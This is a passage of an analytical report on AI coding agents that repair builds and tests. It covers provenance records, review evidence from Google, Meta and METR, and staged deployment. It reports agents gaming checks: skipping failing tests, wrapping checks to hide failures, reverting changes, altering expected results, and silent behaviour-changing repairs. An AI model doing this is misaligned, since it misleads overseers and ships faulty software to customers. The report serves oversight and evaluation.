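Suppose a customer with a 2019 invoice complains about the tax, and the team traces the error to `due_year`. Version 2.3 of the agent has made 400 accepted repairs. With full records, the team can list all 400, pick out the few that pass a date or a year to a function, and inspect those first. It should then search for other agent versions that used the same model, because the fault may not be specific to version 2.3. The label `Assisted-by: LLM` would not be enough for either search. A company that doesn't want to name its supplier can use an internal code for the model, as long as each code refers to one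 fixed version.

SLSA attestations extend the search to released software by connecting each released program to a source commit. The project's history shows whether that commit includes the bad repair, so the team can tell which customers have the wrong calculation.

Undoing a build repair is harder than undoing an ordinary change because it usually brings back the compilation error, so the team needs a replacement first. The record makes this easier by identifying the starting commit, the upstream change and the original error log, so a person or a newer agent can attempt the repair again from the same point. If other developers have since built on the wrong behaviour, they will have to change their code too.

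Reviewers can also use records to decide which repairs to check more closely before accepting them. A team might require closer review whenever no tests ran, the agent needed several builds, or a static rule flagged a missing call. These signs don't prove that a patch is wrong, and the tax record shows that a bad repair can have few of them.

The effect on training data may matter most in the long run. The reference repairs that Li and colleagues gave their judge came from past commits. If an agent wrote such a commit, its shortcut could become the reference for the next agent. Their filters remove pure deletions and repairs that do not compile, but they would miss a replacement such as `return inv.net;`.

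Provenance records let a team leave agent-written repairs out of a dataset, or keep only those that passed checks the agent had not trained against. Leaving them all out is safer at first, but as agents take over more of the work, the remaining human repairs will be fewer and probably less typical. Teams also need to update a repair's record when someone later finds a fault in it, or the bad repair will stay in the data, still marked "passed".

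### Cost and private data

One kernel developer objected that he did not want more bureaucracy to chase people in his part of the project. For an in-house agent, software can fill in nearly all of the record, and the text takes little space. If a trace takes one megabyte, 10,000 repairs need about 10 gigabytes. Keeping an old build runnable takes more storage and effort, because the team has to keep the compiler, the settings and every outside package. The LinkedIn team's trouble with rebuilding past fixes suggests that a commit identifier alone is often not enough to rerun a build.

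Privacy is a more serious objection. An error log can reveal internal file names, and a trace can capture passwords or customer data that the agent read. Even the model's name may be confidential, as Ts'o noted about developers who test unreleased products. A team can remove secrets before storing a log, restrict who may read it, and publish only its digest. An auditor who later gets access can check the log against the digest to confirm that it is the original. But a digest does little to hide something easy to guess, such as a short password, because an attacker can compute the digests of likely values and compare them.

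Deleting logs after a fixed period limits the damage from a leak, but also limits how far back a team can investigate. The tax error might appear only when someone pays an invoice issued the previous year, so under a 90-day limit the trace could be gone before anyone had a reason to read it. If the team kept the agent version, commits and check results for longer than the full trace, it could still find the affected repairs, but not see how the agent chose the wrong date.

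## Human review and staged deployment: evidence from practice

The provenance record for the tax repair ends with the name of the person who approved it, and that person did not notice that the date was wrong. Reviewers at Google and Meta have rejected many bad repairs, including some that disabled tests or removed code still in use. It is much less clear how many behaviour-changing repairs they approved, because the companies mostly report how many fixes developers accepted, without checking how many of those were correct.

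### Suggested fixes for broken builds at Google

*Safely repairing broken builds with ML* (Johnston and Tang, 2024) describes a model that Google trained on its own development history. Google keeps a snapshot of the code each time a developer saves a file, and a log of every build. The team used these records to reconstruct what happened between a build first failing and the developer fixing it. The model learned to predict the developer's change from the broken code and the error messages. Because it imitated human fixes, it had no build reward to exploit, but it could still learn any shortcuts that developers took.

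Filters written by Google's engineers remove suggested build fixes with common quality or security problems before developers see them. When a build fails, the developer sees a button in the editor, previews the suggested fix and either applies or discards it. An applied fix then goes through the usual tests, analysis and code review with the rest of the developer's change.

Google gave the suggestions to a randomly chosen half of its developers for 11 weeks. Compared with the other half, they spent about 2% less time on each change, both while coding it and after sending it for review, and submitted about 2% more changes per week. These averages include changes that never had a build failure, so the saving on each repaired failure could be much larger. Google has since made the suggestions available to all its developers, and about 34% of those who break a build in a given month apply at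 least one.

To measure safety, the team compared changes made with the help of a suggested fix against changes made without one. It found no detectable difference in how often developers rolled the changes back or in how often the changes caused new failures in sanitizers, tools that detect memory errors and similar faults.

This is weaker evidence than the productivity results. Developers decided which suggestions to accept, so the two sets of changes may differ in other ways, and random assignment does not correct for that. Johnston and Tang also give no rates or margins of error, so readers cannot tell how large a difference the comparison might have missed. Neither measure is well suited to detecting silent changes in behaviour. Lowering the fallback tax rate causes no memory error, and a team would roll it back only after somebody noticed the wrong totals.

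The developers in this trial were also unusually well placed to judge a fix, because they were working on the code when it broke and knew what they wanted it to do. In the tax example, by contrast, another team's change breaks the invoicing code, so the reviewer first has to find out what the new parameter means.

### Agents that repair failing tests

More recent reports from Google and Meta describe agents that repair failing tests, not broken builds. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's FlowAgent, which skips any change that does not compile. When a developer's unfinished change fails its tests, the agent has up to 30 minutes to find a fix, and the system shows the fix only if the tests then pass. Before launch, three experienced developers examined the agent's results on 195 failures and judged the fix correct in 131 (67%). They did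 not own the code, so they may have misjudged some fixes.

Meta's agent works on tests that already fail in the shared code. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) reports on its use from February to April 2025. The table shows what developers at Google and Meta did with the fixes. Google's figures are for changes that received a fix, and Meta's are for individual patches.

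| | Google's FlowAgent | Meta's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offered to developers | 295,508 | 1,589 |
| Previewed (Google) or reviewed (Meta) | 65,069 (22%) | 1,285 (81%) |
| Applied (Google) or merged (Meta) | 28,554 (10%) | 405 (25%) |

These acceptance rates are weak evidence of how many fixes were correct. Most of Google's developers never opened the fix, and some who opened it then typed the same correction themselves. In a sample of 100 comments from Meta's engineers, 47 concerned tests that somebody had already fixed or that failed at random.

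The fixes that developers previewed but did not apply are more informative. Ziftci and colleagues examined some of them and found that FlowAgent sometimes made the tests pass by marking a failing test to be skipped, wrapping a test's check in error handling that hid the failure, or undoing the developer's own change. This method cannot reveal any shortcuts that developers accepted, and the paper reports no audit of the 28,554 applied fixes.

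FlowAgent's instructions also suggest changing a test's expected results as a possible repair. This is often right, since a developer may have meant to change the program's behaviour, but it can also hide a fault. If somebody comments out the tax call, a test that expects a total of 110 fails because the program returns 120. Changing the expected total to 120 makes the test pass, and a reviewer who looks only at the test might think the tax had gone up.

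Some developers rejected fixes because of what they would do to the program. One at Google did not want a list sorted, and one at Meta noticed that a patch would remove a setting that a live program still used. Both fixes had passed the tests, so rejecting them required someone who knew what the program was for. The same knowledge can show that an odd-looking patch is reasonable. Another Meta engineer first thought the agent had been foolish to comment out a check in a test, then realised that an earlier change had deliberately switched off the function being checked.

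Meta's automatic filters left much of this work to people. Each patch had to make the failing test pass, satisfy an LLM judge and get through automated builds and tests of other affected code. Maddila and colleagues tried the judge on 244 patches that engineers had already labelled. It rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the 57 acceptable ones, so 115 of the 161 patches it passed (71%) were unacceptable. (Their table attaches the precision and recall figures to the wrong classes, so these numbers come from the counts in their text.)

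Finding a suitable reviewer was sometimes difficult. Some engineers wrote that they did not know the code well enough and asked a colleague to look. About a fifth of the patches never received a review. Meta responded by making the patch descriptions clearer and introducing incentives to review more AI-generated code. Such incentives could backfire if they reward the number of reviews, because approving a patch is the quickest way to complete a review.

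Companies now also sell build repair. Bitrise's *AI build fixer* puts its fix in a pull request, which a new build can then check. If that build runs no tests, it only repeats the check that the fix was meant to pass. Whoever merges the pull request may be the only person who could notice a deletion.

### What maintainers refuse

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how experienced maintainers judge patches that have passed automated tests. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from an agent or a person.

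The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to allow for disagreement between reviewers, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

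For each refusal, the maintainer chose a main reason: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. METR's text does not give the number of refusals for each reason, and so gives no precise split between behaviour and style. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that many of the refusals were for functional errors. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more test-passing patches that failed to fix the issue than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, while Claude 4 Opus had more whose only fault was code quality.

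The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the agents could not revise their patches after a review, although human contributors normally can. An earlier METR study used one model on 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Its tasks were much harder, so the results of the two studies are not directly comparable.

The more serious limitation for behaviour-changing repairs is that nobody independently checked the patches maintainers accepted, so METR's rejection figures don't show how many wrong patches they missed. The maintainers also had no tests to run, which made the review harder than usual. Wang et al. and Yu et al. have already identified wrong patches that pass SWE-bench's original tests. Researchers could mix those patches with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers accept.

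*Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (Cambronero, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how developers use plausible patches when most of them are wrong. Two groups of developers tried to repair faults in C programs, and both groups were shown the faulty line. One group also received five generated patches for that line. All five had passed validation, but only one was correct.

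The group with the patches did not produce more correct repairs and was no faster. Its members concentrated on understanding the fault and how each patch related to the original code. Recognising the correct patch may have taken as much understanding as writing one. The wrong patches may have misled some members, but the time spent comparing patches could also explain the lack of benefit. A reviewer of a build repair usually sees only one patch, which already builds, and so has less reason to consider alternatives.

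### Twice as many pull requests to review

Careful review takes time, and AI tools increase the amount of code that needs it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026, active developers were writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored.

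The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had less attention for each change, although someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

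The people who did review AI-authored code do not seem to have approved it without careful review. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge, after adjustment for size, author and month. This is only a correlation, since pull requests labelled as AI-authored may also involve more complex work.

The merge rate changed little, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. In the week after opening an AI-authored pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These developers were apparently busier in general, and there was little sign that they spent extra time repairing their own AI-written code.

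He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that slower or less visible costs remain possible. One result is consistent with such costs. They estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code.

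He and colleagues summarise earlier field studies, which found that projects accept agent-written pull requests less often than human ones but merge them faster. They divide the work in their own data into features, bug fixes, maintenance and reverts. These categories are too broad to show what happened to changes in tests, build settings or error handling, where an agent can most easily hide a failure.

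### What a flat revert rate can miss

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes a month and normally reverts 200. It then introduces a repair agent, and 50 of the agent's repairs each month silently change behaviour. If developers notice and revert five of these within the month, reverts rise from 200 to 205. The monthly figure would often vary by about 14 in either direction by chance, so nobody would see the increase.

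Reverts are an especially poor measure for build repairs. Undoing a repair usually breaks the build again, so a team will probably replace a bad one with a new fix, which the records count as a bug fix rather than a revert. A fault can also take longer to appear than the study period. The revert measure that He and colleagues use is also limited because it counts how many pull requests are themselves reverts and does not track whether each AI-authored change was later undone.

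The flat rate of reverts and urgent fixes is some evidence that agents rarely introduced obvious faults. If they had often replaced working functions with stubs that billed every customer zero, the rate should have risen sharply. It provides little evidence about faults that people are slower to notice, such as a lowered fallback rate or a year taken from the wrong date.

A direct audit would be more informative and need not be large. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen repairs that developers accepted and find none wrong, the true share of wrong repairs is probably below about 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). For FlowAgent, 300 repairs is roughly one in a hundred of the fixes that developers applied. The estimate depends on the experts recognising wrong repairs, so they would need the original change, the right tests and preferably help from someone who knows the code.

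### A staged process for the tax repair

Meta introduced its repair agent gradually, starting with 10% of the test failures, then moving to 50% and finally to all of them. Early on, team members also checked a random sample of its patches by hand. LinkedIn's live comparison tried a model on real failures for a limited time. Both are sensible ways to discover problems early, but neither company measured whether a gradual introduction led to fewer bad repairs than an immediate one.

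The company can also release each repaired program gradually, to a few customers before the rest. For the invoicing program, the whole process might look like this:

| Step | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed repair | The agent edits a copy of the code and cannot reach live invoices | Engineering judgement |
| Automatic checks | Run tests with and without a region, then a differential test against the last version that built | Evidence that such checks reject many wrong patches and miss some |
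| Closer review | Ask the tax team if the patch removes a call, disables a test or has to choose a value | Partial evidence: developers have refused such patches, but their miss rate is unknown |
| Limited release | Use the repaired program for 5% of customers | Engineering judgement |
| Monitoring | Compare its totals with those of the previous release | Engineering judgement |
| Reversal | Return to the previous release and correct any wrong invoices | Engineering judgement |

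Meta added a check that fails a patch if it largely reverses the change that broke the test. Google is adding a step to FlowAgent that looks for removed tests and reversed changes. These rules would not flag the repair that uses the payment date, because it removes nothing. Under the table's rules, a repair therefore also goes to the tax team when the agent has to choose a value for a new parameter. The tax team added the parameter and could say in a minute which date it needs.

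Monitoring has to compare results, since none of the faulty tax repairs crashes the program. The previous release still works, so the team can run it on the same invoices without sending its output to customers. As with differential testing, a person then has to decide which differences the upstream change required.

A limited release can easily miss a rare fault. If the company sends 10,000 invoices a week, a week's trial with 5% of customers might cover 500 of them. A fault that affects one invoice in a thousand has only about a 39% chance of appearing in that trial. The payment-date fault appears only when the invoice date and the due date fall in different years. If customers have 30 days to pay, that happens only for invoices issued in December, so a trial in October would not reveal it in new invoices, however many customers it included.

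The company can return to the previous release without a working build, because it still has the older compiled program and can use it while somebody writes a better fix. Going back stops new errors but does not recall invoices that customers have already paid, so the team also needs to know which invoices the faulty version produced.

### Mandatory review or automatic acceptance

The main argument for reviewing every repair is that automatic checks miss many problems. Meta's engineers merged only 31.5% of the patches they reviewed, although each had passed the test, the judge and the wider automated checks. A refusal did not always mean the patch was wrong, since some tests no longer needed fixing. But in Meta's trial on security faults, experts also examined patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected more than half. Reviewers may also know things that the checks have no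 access to, such as whether a setting is still in use.

If a rule requires more review than people have time for, reviewers may approve repairs with little scrutiny. The approver's name could then make a repair look safer than it is. Waiting for a reviewer can also delay everyone who depends on the code while the build stays broken. *PhantomRun* (2026), a research system for embedded software, is designed to repair compilation errors without human involvement. Its best configuration succeeded 45% of the time, and most of its repairs were small, local edits.

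A small edit can still be risky, as the two characters that comment out the tax call show. A better test is whether the repair can change what the program does. If the tax team only renames `tax_rate`, a tool can confirm that the repair just updates the name and that every call passes the same arguments to the same function. Accepting that repair automatically seems reasonable. Adding a missing header file needs a further check because in C++ it can make the compiler choose a different version of a function. The repair that adds the year should go to a reviewer because someone has to decide which year is correct.

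None of these companies has directly tested either policy. The company that He and colleagues studied introduced automatic approval, but not at random, and only near the end of the study period. A fair trial would randomly assign low-risk repairs to human review or automatic acceptance, then have experts audit both groups without knowing which was which.

Until someone runs such a trial, a team could automatically accept a few narrow types of repair and audit a sample of them. If the team handles 400 repairs a month and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 100 hours. If 100 of the repairs remove code or choose a value, reviewing those and a random 5% of the other 300 takes about 29 hours. The team could use some of the saved time to ask the people who made the upstream change, which is how a reviewer would have found the wrong date in the tax repair.
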